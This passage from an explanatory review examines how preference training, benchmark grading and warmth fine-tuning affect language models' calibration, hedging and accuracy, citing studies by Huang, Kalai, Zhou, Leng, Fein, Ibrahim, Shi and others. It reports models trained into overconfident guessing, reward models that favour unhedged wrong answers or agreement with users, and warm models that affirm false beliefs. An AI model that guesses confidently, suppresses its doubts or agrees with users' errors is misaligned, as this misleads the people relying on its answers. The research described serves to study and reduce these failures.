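The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin Δ measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than it did at the start. It begins at zero, where the loss is 0.693. When *β*Δ reaches 2 the loss is 0.127, and at 4 it is 0.018. A wider margin always lowers the loss, so no margin is wide enough to minimise it. Huang and colleagues state a theorem that the push to widen the margin weakens but never reaches zero.

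Training has no stopping point because the labels are one-sided. If 100 people compared the same two answers and split 60 to 40, the loss would be lowest where σ(*β*Δ) is 0.6, and training would stop widening the margin there. If the pair appears only once in the data, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, just as it would if all 100 people had chosen the same answer.

A wider margin between two training answers doesn't necessarily make a model more confident on other questions. To test whether it does, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO for ten passes through the same data, long enough to reveal any runaway growth. The gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens grew from 3.61 after the first pass to 4.51 after the tenth, so the top token went from about 37 times as likely as the runner-up to about 91 times. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.282 to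 0.410, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The fall in accuracy can explain at most 0.047 of the 0.128 increase in ECE, so most of the increase came from higher confidence.

The researchers also trained a version with a cap on the margin. After ten passes, it made 1,480 errors at 95% confidence or more, compared with 2,137 without the cap. This supports the idea that growing margins produce some of these errors.

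However, the cap did little to limit the rise in average confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence rose from about 76% to 83.9% after ten passes, both with the cap (47.6% + 36.3%) and without it (42.9% + 41.0%). The capped model had a lower ECE because it kept its accuracy. Since confidence rose about equally in both versions, margin growth can't fully explain the rise.

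The effect also varies between models. Qwen3 8B showed no runaway growth under DPO. In a version of Llama 3.1, the gap grew only from 1.77 to 1.86, but confident errors still rose from 102 to 132.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Rewards can also teach a model to answer when it should decline. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even guessing a date with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than leaving the question blank.

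The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers also reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than a reply with factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, shows how this grading can favour the less reliable model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions. The last column of the table shows scores calculated from their figures, with a point subtracted for each wrong answer.

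| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions if errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's earlier score was lower because it declined to answer more often, rather than because it was less able to answer correctly.

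Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and "I don't know" earns zero. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right should expect this score:

$$p-(1-p)L$$

The score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set that fraction equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

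$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version lists it as 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. At exactly 75%, answering and not answering score the same on average. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%.

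The researchers want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and decline to answer when it is large. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below the zero it would have got by answering "I don't know" to every question.

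Kalai and colleagues also show why a developer who looks only at accuracy might reject a method that reduces errors. They had each model answer every question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. With no penalty stated in the question, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. With one point off for each error, its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

The argument shows which behaviour the grading rewards, but not how much of a model's overconfidence comes from that grading. Benchmarks may influence a model only indirectly, through the data, methods and versions developers choose. The incentive is more direct when the training reward uses the same grading.

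Giving "I don't know" a zero also doesn't explain why a model would leave out its doubts when it guesses. If the grader checks only the date, "Probably 30 September" gets the same score as "30 September", so a model could answer every question and still tell the user how unsure it is. Training would remove the hedge only if the hedged answer scored lower.

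## Do reward models penalise hedging?

Reward models usually give an answer a lower score if it opens with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but". They do this whether the answer is right or wrong, so an assistant trained on these scores may stop voicing doubts that users need to hear. The cause is less clear, because human raters seem to penalise hedges much less than reward models do, and in at least one setting AI judges have given hedged answers higher scores.

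### Plain statements, emphasis and hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They had it score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply opened with a plain phrase ("It's"), a hedge ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") or a strengthener, which adds emphasis ("I'm 100% certain it's").

The team also tested how people respond to such phrases. They showed 25 people 106 trivia questions each, along with the opening of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the AI or look up the answer.

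| Wording | Average reward score | How often people relied on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.029 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.818 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.855 | 10% |

The scores mean something only in relation to each other. In standard preference training, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater would prefer the first reply. For a plain statement and a hedge, this is:

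$$P(\text{plain preferred})=\sigma\big(4.029-(-1.855)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5.884}}\approx0.997$$

The reward model's scores imply that raters would choose the plain wording roughly 997 times out of 1,000, though this figure comes from average scores and individual pairs will vary. RLHF raises the probability of high-scoring answers exponentially, so a gap of this size could almost eliminate hedges from an assistant's replies.

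The reward model also gave lower scores to emphatic statements. By the same calculation, it would favour a plain statement over an emphatic one with a probability of 0.96. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to state its answers plainly, without insisting that it is certain. Users may not notice the difference, since people relied on plain statements almost as often as on emphatic ones.

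Some penalty for hedging may be reasonable when a reward model can't check the answer, because a hedge can be a sign that the answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine assistants from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, often prompting them to express how certain they were. The assistants were right in 53% of the answers that expressed certainty and 32% of those that hedged.

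Hedges help people decide when to rely on an AI's answer. In a trivia game with 50 questions, players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When the AI sounded certain only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, the AI was emphatic about five wrong answers early in the game. Players made the right choice 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones, even though the AI's wording had become reliable again.

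### Scores for stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested numerical confidence scores instead of phrases. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random score to each reply, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

The researchers first compared two copies of the same reply that differed only in this confidence number. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the reply was the better or the worse of the pair. When the researchers then gave the worse reply a high number and the better reply a low one, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than they had without the numbers.

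Leng and colleagues tested whether assistants pick up this bias by comparing two models before and after preference training. One was trained with DPO and the other with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Before this training, both models gave a range of confidence scores on a test of common sense. Afterwards, their scores clustered near the top of the scale.

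The team trained Llama 3 8B with ordinary PPO and tested it on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence scores fell in 9 of the 12 tests, which indicates better calibration, although the team describes PPO as harming calibration.

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of the 12 tests because accuracy rose by more than average confidence did. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, average confidence rose in all 12 tests, by between 0.2 and 2.3 percentage points. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 98.5% before PPO (54.8% accuracy + 43.7% ECE) to 99.6% afterwards (73.9% + 25.7%).

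The ordinary PPO prompts did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had few chances to reward a high one. In a second run, the researchers kept the same reward model but asked for a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. This tested the bias more directly and had a much larger effect.

| Llama 3 8B on professional knowledge questions | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
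|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 48.0% | 0.431 | 91% |
| After ordinary PPO | 50.5% | 0.408 | 91% |
| After PPO with requests for confidence | 50.1% | 0.495 | nearly 100% |

After the second run, the estimated average confidence was at least 96% in all 12 tests. The confidence scores also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On science questions answered without step-by-step reasoning, a right answer had a 61% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one before PPO, counting ties as half. After the second run, the chance was 50%, which is no better than guessing. In Mistral 7B, which the team trained with a different reward model, adding the requests raised confidence only slightly.

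### The same answer with and without a hedge

The random numbers in Leng and colleagues' test were unrelated to whether a reply was true. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers, which let them check whether reward models penalise a hedge even when it is appropriate. They wrote each answer both as "The answer is ..." and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...".

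A reward model that knows the subject should rank the four possible replies in this order, where *r* is the score:

$$r(\text{right})\ge r(\text{right, hedged})\ge r(\text{wrong, hedged})\ge r(\text{wrong})$$

This matches the order in OpenAI's rules for its assistants. A hedge should lower the score of a right answer, because it makes the reply less useful, but raise the score of a wrong one.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. One was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. The other four were among the highest-scoring models available on RewardBench 2, which tests how often a reward model ranks the best reply first.

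The table's middle column shows how often a wrong answer scored higher with a hedge than without one, as a range across the four sets. The last column shows how much less often the reward model scored the right answer above a wrong one when the right answer had a hedge.

| Reward model | Wrong answer scored higher with a hedge | Accuracy lost when the right answer had a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 points |
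| AllenAI Llama 8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points |

In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the plain wrong answer usually scored higher than the hedged one. The exception was the AllenAI model on general knowledge, where the hedged answer scored higher 63% of the time.

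Adding a hedge to the right answer cut the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In many cases, they scored the hedged right answer below an unhedged wrong one. On school mathematics, Skywork Llama 8B scored the hedged right answer higher only 27% of the time. An assistant trained on those comparisons would usually get a higher reward for an unhedged wrong answer than for a hedged right one.

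The researchers also checked whether reward models penalised hedging less on questions they couldn't answer. Skywork Llama 8B barely did. It scored the plain right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on academic questions it could answer, and 98.6% of the time on those it got wrong. The AllenAI model distinguished between the two much better on general knowledge questions, with figures of 85% and 24%, so a reward model can learn to respond to hedges more sensibly.

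A developer who chose a reward model by its overall accuracy could easily pick one with a strong bias against hedges. Of the five models, Skywork Llama 8B had the highest accuracy on RewardBench 2, at 89%, and the second-largest hedging penalty. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest penalty but an accuracy of only 26%.

In Fein and colleagues' test, the OpenAssistant model favoured the plain version of a wrong answer 61% to 73% of the time. The earlier figure of 0.997 comes from Zhou and colleagues, who averaged over many phrases, some of them more doubtful than "I'm not entirely sure". Both studies found a penalty for hedging, but its size depends heavily on the wording.

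### Where does the penalty come from?

Reward models may learn to penalise hedging from human raters. Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets used for the OpenAssistant model and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. A text with a hedge therefore had about a 47% chance of being the chosen one. The figure for strengtheners, which add emphasis, was 48%, so raters penalised them almost as much as hedges.

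These small differences can't explain the reward model's scores by themselves. Suppose raters saw otherwise identical replies and chose the plain one over the hedged one 53% of the time. The score difference that best fits those choices is:

$$\ln\frac{5.02}{4.47}\approx0.12$$

The actual difference between plain statements and hedges was 5.88, about 50 times as large. The comparison is rough, since the datasets contain long and varied texts while the test used short replies about capital cities. But it suggests that the reward model had learned a much stronger preference than the raters had on average.

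Even the small difference may not reflect a dislike of hedging. Hedged answers are more likely to be wrong, so raters may have rejected some of them for their errors. One of the four datasets also has "synthetic" in its name and may not record human choices. Zhou and colleagues did not run the direct test of asking raters to choose between the same answer with and without a hedge. The experiment in which people relied on hedged replies only 10% of the time doesn't show that they disliked hedging either, because someone who looks up an answer after reading "I'm not sure" may be grateful for the warning.

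Reward models are known to exaggerate other weak patterns. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (0.36). The researchers did not test hedges, but a reward model could exaggerate a mild preference for plain statements in the same way.

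Raters' working conditions could add to the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and that raters who must choose when they are unsure may record a preference they don't have. Hedging could be one of those superficial features, since raters can notice it without checking whether the answer is right. However, the paper's warning is general and does not show that hurried raters reject hedged answers.

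Annotation guidelines need not penalise hedges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on a method for producing preference data, includes a scoring guide for honesty and uncertainty. The guide gives the lowest score to "confidently incorrect" answers and the highest to answers that are correct and confident, or that have minor mistakes but are precise about where they may be wrong. Guidelines like this could work against the bias if the honesty score has enough weight relative to the annotator's ratings of other qualities.

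The example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) are another possible source. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted expressions of certainty and doubt in 10,000 examples from each of four SFT datasets. Strengtheners, which express certainty, outnumbered hedges in every dataset except the one for Tülu 3. But in three of the four datasets, most of the expressions were neutral or ambiguous, so the imbalance is hard to interpret.

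Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models and found that the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF version did the reverse. This suggests that preference training had more effect than supervised fine-tuning, and is consistent with a reward model biased against hedging, although OpenAI may have changed other things between the versions.

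### When vague or hedged answers score higher

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results on vagueness seem to point the other way. In their example, the specific answer is that regular exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version is that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being".

The team wrote specific and vague answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing, and collected three human judgements on each pair. Four reward models chose the vague answer much more often than people did and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Three commercial models used as judges also favoured vague answers more than people did. The researchers suggest that training data may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong.

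This is consistent with the findings on hedging. A reward model could favour vague answers and still penalise "I'm not sure", because a vague answer need not express any doubt. The sentence about exercise, for example, contains four claims, all unqualified. An assistant could then learn to avoid being caught in an error by being vague, without telling the user what it doesn't know.

Stronger counter-evidence comes from models that describe images. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) reworded 96 answers from such a model without changing the claims about the image. They changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be" and added introductions such as "Based on the visual information in the image".

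Three AI judges (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) scored the rewritten answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average. Each judge also flagged fewer of the rewritten answers as containing invented details, but only by one to three answers.

Liang and colleagues then looked at an existing set of preferences from AI judges and found 1.48 times as many hedges in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones. After DPO on these preferences, the model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before.

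These judges were looking for claims that the image did not support, and if the image shows no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is a smaller error than "there is a dog". That may be why they treated hedges differently from the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. The rewriting also added introductory phrases as well as hedges, so the hedges may account for only part of the increase in scores.

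The results show that preference training can make a model hedge more, depending on what the judge rewards, but more hedging is not necessarily more honest. The judges gave higher scores to answers with added hedges, even though the researchers had added them without regard to whether each claim was true. A model trained this way could learn to write "appears to be" out of habit, and users would still not know which claims to doubt.

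### Rewarding agreement and confident wording

Reward models also favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Sahoo (2026) tested whether rewarding both agreement with the user and confident wording would damage calibration, in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*.

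Sahoo trained Qwen3 8B on 3,000 trivia questions in which the user proposed a wrong answer and asked the model to agree. A reply earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 point for disagreeing and earned 0.2 points for doing neither. Any reply could earn up to 0.5 more by including words such as "certainly" and "definitely". Sahoo then measured token confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions without user suggestions.

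| Version of Qwen3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| After SFT on correct trivia answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| After rewards for agreement and confident wording | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The experiment showed no collapse in calibration, despite the paper's title. The rewards raised expected calibration error (ECE) by only 0.006. If the rewards had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 38% of the time.

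The result makes a very large effect of this particular training unlikely, because even the distance from the bottom of the first interval to the top of the last is only 0.06. By comparison, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an average rise of 0.158 between base models and their post-trained versions in chat format. A smaller effect could still exist, and Sahoo estimates that detecting a rise of 0.006 would take roughly 5,000 to 10,000 test questions.

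It is also unclear how sycophantic the training made the model, because Sahoo does not report how often it agreed with wrong answers afterwards. Before training, the model corrected the user's wrong answer in two of the three replies that Sahoo examined, so the training had to overcome a strong tendency to correct users. If the model still corrected most wrong answers after training, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens to a model that has become sycophantic.

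The scoring rule may also have weakened the training. It counted a reply as agreement if the reply mentioned the user's wrong answer and contained no word from a list of disagreement words, such as "wrong" or "incorrect". In one early reply, the model said that Keanu Reeves is an actor, not a painter, and suggested Edgar Degas instead. The part that Sahoo quotes contains none of the listed words, so under the rule as written it would earn 0.2 points, or a full point if the user had spelled Reeves's name correctly. The model could therefore earn a reward while correcting the user.

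The experiment also did not reproduce the hedging penalty. A hedged reply that neither agreed nor disagreed earned 0.2 points, more than a clear correction would. Sahoo calls the starting model a base model but also describes it as instruction-tuned. If earlier post-training had already made it overconfident, the experiment could detect only additional overconfidence.

Sahoo rewarded confident words but measured token probabilities, so the model may have started to say "certainly" more often while its probabilities on multiple-choice questions barely changed. Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence, which rose to nearly 100% in Llama 3 8B when the training prompts included a request for it. The two results are compatible because a reward can change how sure a model sounds without changing its token probabilities much.

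## Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

In a large 2026 experiment, models trained to sound warmer gave more wrong answers than their original versions. Researchers disagree about whether the warmth was the cause, because a later study found similar drops in accuracy after training models on ordinary answers that nobody had made warmer. The disagreement comes from the teams' different choices of control.

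### The same answers in a warmer voice

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, report the final version of the experiment they first described in 2025. They collected 1,617 ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, that users had shared publicly. They drew equally on factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, requests that ChatGPT had refused, and everything else. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply as if it came from the user's closest and most supportive friend, keeping every fact and adding little length. They then compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

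The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the warmer replies. All five had already been trained as assistants, so the experiment compares each assistant with a warmer version of itself. An automatic warmth score rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the team tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

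The tests covered trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical exam questions reworded as questions about a relative (MedQA), and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models gave open-ended answers, and GPT-4o marked an answer wrong only if it contradicted the right answer or agreed with a known wrong one.

The researchers also asked the questions with extra sentences in front of them. Some expressed an emotion, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Others described the user's relationship with the model or how much was at stake. In half of the conditions, the user also stated a false belief about the answer.

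The warm models made more errors on the plain questions in every test. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was an estimated 7.43 points, based on a statistical model that accounts for differences between the tests and between the five models.

*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) compares two models' answers to whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model said yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm model said that there were "lots of differing opinions" about the missions. Expressing doubt about an established fact, as the warm model did, is no more candid than stating an error confidently.

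### From 7 points to 30

The paper's summary reports a much larger increase, with error rates 10 to 30 points higher in the warm models. The gap between 7.43 and 30 comes from differences between models and in how the questions were asked. The table shows how many percentage points higher each warm model's error rate was than the original model's, averaged over the four tests. Its figures are from the 2025 version by Ibrahim and colleagues.

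| Model | Plain question | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The full set covers 18 ways of asking each model, or 90 results in all. About a third reach 10 points, and most of those come from Mistral Small and Qwen. The highest is 27.5 points, for Qwen when a sad user states a false belief. The headline range therefore describes the worst third of the results, and a typical user asking a plain question would see a smaller effect.

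The press release adds to the confusion by saying that warm models made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the increase is 5 percentage points, but the model makes 50% more mistakes. The average relative increase across the four tests was about 60%.

When users expressed sadness, the average gap widened to 11.9 points in the statistical model. In the table, however, it widened in only three of the five AI models. In Mistral Small and GPT-4o, the gap was smaller than it was for plain questions. Anger and happiness made no significant difference on average, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. There is good evidence that a user's sadness can make some warm models less accurate.

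When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', averaged across all emotional and other contexts. The gap was 7.6 points even when users stated no belief, so not all of it is due to sycophancy. The false belief added the other 3.4 points. The paper's statement that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs needs the same caution. When users stated a false belief with no other context, the average error rate was 23.5% for the original models and 32.1% for the warm ones, a 37% increase, but the warm models would have got some of those questions wrong anyway.

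### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models two general tests, MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. Scores barely changed, except that Llama 8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. Llama 8B had lost almost nothing on the plain questions in the main experiment, whereas the other models had lost accuracy on those questions but barely changed on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

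Adjusting for answer length reduced the average rise in errors only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Length could have mattered because warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the original models' replies, and a longer reply has more chances to include the right answer.

The most informative check was to train Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on cold answers, which GPT-4o produced by rewriting the same conversations in a direct, concise and unemotional style. On plain questions, the cold Llama 70B was 7.1 points more accurate than the original, while the warm version was 4.8 points less accurate. The cold Qwen 32B was 1.2 points less accurate than the original, and the warm version was 9.7 points less accurate. Across all three models, the cold version made significantly fewer errors than the warm one in 79% of comparisons.

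The team used identical settings to train the warm and cold versions of the two open models. The GPT-4o comparison is weaker because the team had to cut the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, by more than half for the cold version. Cold GPT-4o may have stayed accurate partly because the training changed it less.

The team also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) instead of training for it. Qwen's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief, but Llama 70B became slightly more accurate in 15 of the 18 conditions. The researchers describe the effect of prompting as weaker and less consistent than that of training.

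On three of the four tests, the team did not score replies in which a model refused or said it didn't know, though these replies are relevant to candour. A program identified them by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Each model gave about 14,000 medical replies. Warmth training cut the number excluded from 708 to 56 in Llama 8B and from 633 to 50 in Llama 70B, while the cold version of Llama 70B had 710.

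The warm Llama models may therefore have become less likely to acknowledge that they couldn't answer. But the phrases also pick up safety refusals, and Mistral Small's refusals on trivia rose from 14 to 147. If the Llama models got every newly answered medical question wrong, those answers would add four to five points to their error rates on that test.

### Similar losses without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the original experiment lacked a necessary control, a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. They rebuilt the dataset from the same source at almost ten times its original size (15,870 conversations) and made three versions of it.

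The untoned version contained ChatGPT's original answers, and the warm version contained the same answers rewritten with the earlier study's warmth prompt. An adaptive version matched the tone to the request. It was direct about facts, mathematics and code, firm when correcting a user's mistake, professional about medical and other high-stakes topics, and warm with users who wanted support.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on each version, with identical settings, and ran 11 tests. Three of the tests, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, also appear in the earlier study. The table shows the average drop on those three, in percentage points.

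| Training answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untoned | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| Warm | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Adaptive | 3.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |

Warmth can't be responsible for most of the accuracy loss in this experiment, because the untoned models lost just as much as the warm ones. The warm models lost 5.9 points, not far from the 7.3 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found on the same three tests. On school mathematics, untoned training lowered DeepSeek's score from 82% to 55% and Llama's from 39% to 25%, while the warm versions scored 59% and 41%.

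Shi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The training conversations run over several turns and move between topics, whereas the tests mostly ask one factual or reasoning question at a time. Further training on one kind of text can make a model worse at other kinds, which researchers call forgetting. If they are right, any fine-tuning on shared ChatGPT conversations would lower the scores, and earlier researchers mistook the effect of the data for an effect of the tone.

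Warmth may still have had a small effect. The warm versions of Llama and Qwen lost 1.7 and 0.7 points more than the untoned versions. Only DeepSeek did better with warm answers, which evens out the overall averages.

### What each control can show

Mismatch is a poor explanation for the results of the first study. The warm and cold models learned from the same conversations, so if those conversations had damaged the models, the cold versions should have got worse too. The mathematics scores are also evidence against it. None of the five warm models lost more than 3 points on GSM8K, the test on which Shi and colleagues saw some of their largest falls. They don't discuss the cold control, and they describe earlier studies as often training mainly on empathetic dialogue, but Ibrahim and colleagues' data was an even mix of six kinds of request.

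The cold control also has a weakness, because cold answers aren't neutral. Training on them raised Llama 70B's accuracy by 7.1 points, perhaps because a terse style encourages a model to commit to the answer. A similar benefit could hide damage from the conversations. In Qwen 32B, the cold style would have to offset 8.5 points of damage for the conversations to explain the whole warm loss. That is possible, given Llama 70B's gain, but nothing in the Qwen results suggests it. The cold control shows that tone affects accuracy, but not how much of the difference comes from warmth doing harm and how much from coldness helping.

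The first study compared two rewritten versions of the answers and had no neutral one. Shi and colleagues' untoned answers are closer to neutral, but a model had rewritten only the warm and adaptive answers, so the versions differed in more than tone. The rewriting may also have tidied or corrected those answers, which could make warm training look less harmful than it is.

The amount of training also differs. Each open model in the first study was trained on about 3,200 conversations over two passes. Shi and colleagues trained three small models on almost five times as many, at twice the learning rate. In the first study, only the smallest model clearly lost general knowledge. Both teams could therefore be right about their own experiments. Heavy fine-tuning may damage small models whatever the tone, while lighter fine-tuning may leave larger models intact enough for an effect of warmth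 to show.

The tests differ in ways that could hide such an effect. Ibrahim and colleagues found accuracy losses in free-text answers but little change on multiple-choice questions. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, so of the three shared tests, only TriviaQA required free-text answers. On TriviaQA, warm training lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by 4 points more than untoned training did, but lowered DeepSeek's by 9 points less. The scoring required an exact match, so a friendlier phrasing of the right answer could count as wrong.

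Some baseline scores also look odd. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B got 39% of the mathematics problems right before any new training, compared with 77% in the first study, which let the model reason step by step. Adding the warm system prompt raised the 39% to 65%, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the prompt's detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning. Because the score depends so much on the prompt, a 14-point fall after fine-tuning may reflect a change in how the model sets out its work more than a loss of ability.

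In the sycophancy test, the user states a view on philosophy, politics or language research and then asks for the model's opinion. Llama already sided with the user 96% of the time before the new training, so the test had even less room to show harm from warmth. The questions also have no agreed right answer, so the test is weak evidence of whether a warm model will accept a false medical claim.

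### Warm training on test-like questions

If mismatch is the problem, training on questions that resemble the tests should remove most of the damage. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 such questions covering mathematics, logic, law, medicine, safety, mistaken users and emotional support. GPT-4o answered every question warmly for one version of the data and in a suitable tone for an adaptive version.

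As predicted, warm training now lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA by an average of 0.6 points instead of 5.9. The training data included MedQA questions, which could have offset a loss on that test, but it included nothing from TriviaQA or TruthfulQA, and those scores did not fall much either. At least on these tests, a model can learn from warm answers without becoming noticeably less accurate.

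The result is less reassuring than it looks, because these models gained little warmth on a test in which GPT-4o rated replies to people seeking counselling from 1 to 5. Warm training on the conversations had raised Llama from 3.47 to 4.28 and DeepSeek from 3.55 to 4.49. Training on the test-like questions raised them only to 3.61 and 3.64, and Qwen fell from 3.95 to 3.56. Shi and colleagues point out that the counselling test is narrow. On a broader set of questions, they used six automatic raters, four of which they had trained themselves, plus GPT-4o and Gemini. These ranked the warm models as the most empathetic in 17 of 18 comparisons. Still, the test-like training set had fewer than a third as many examples as the conversations, and lighter training could explain both the smaller gain in warmth and the smaller loss of accuracy.

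The team also ran this experiment without an untoned version. This matters little for the accuracy result, because accuracy hardly fell, but it matters a great deal for honesty.

### Does warmth change what models say under pressure?

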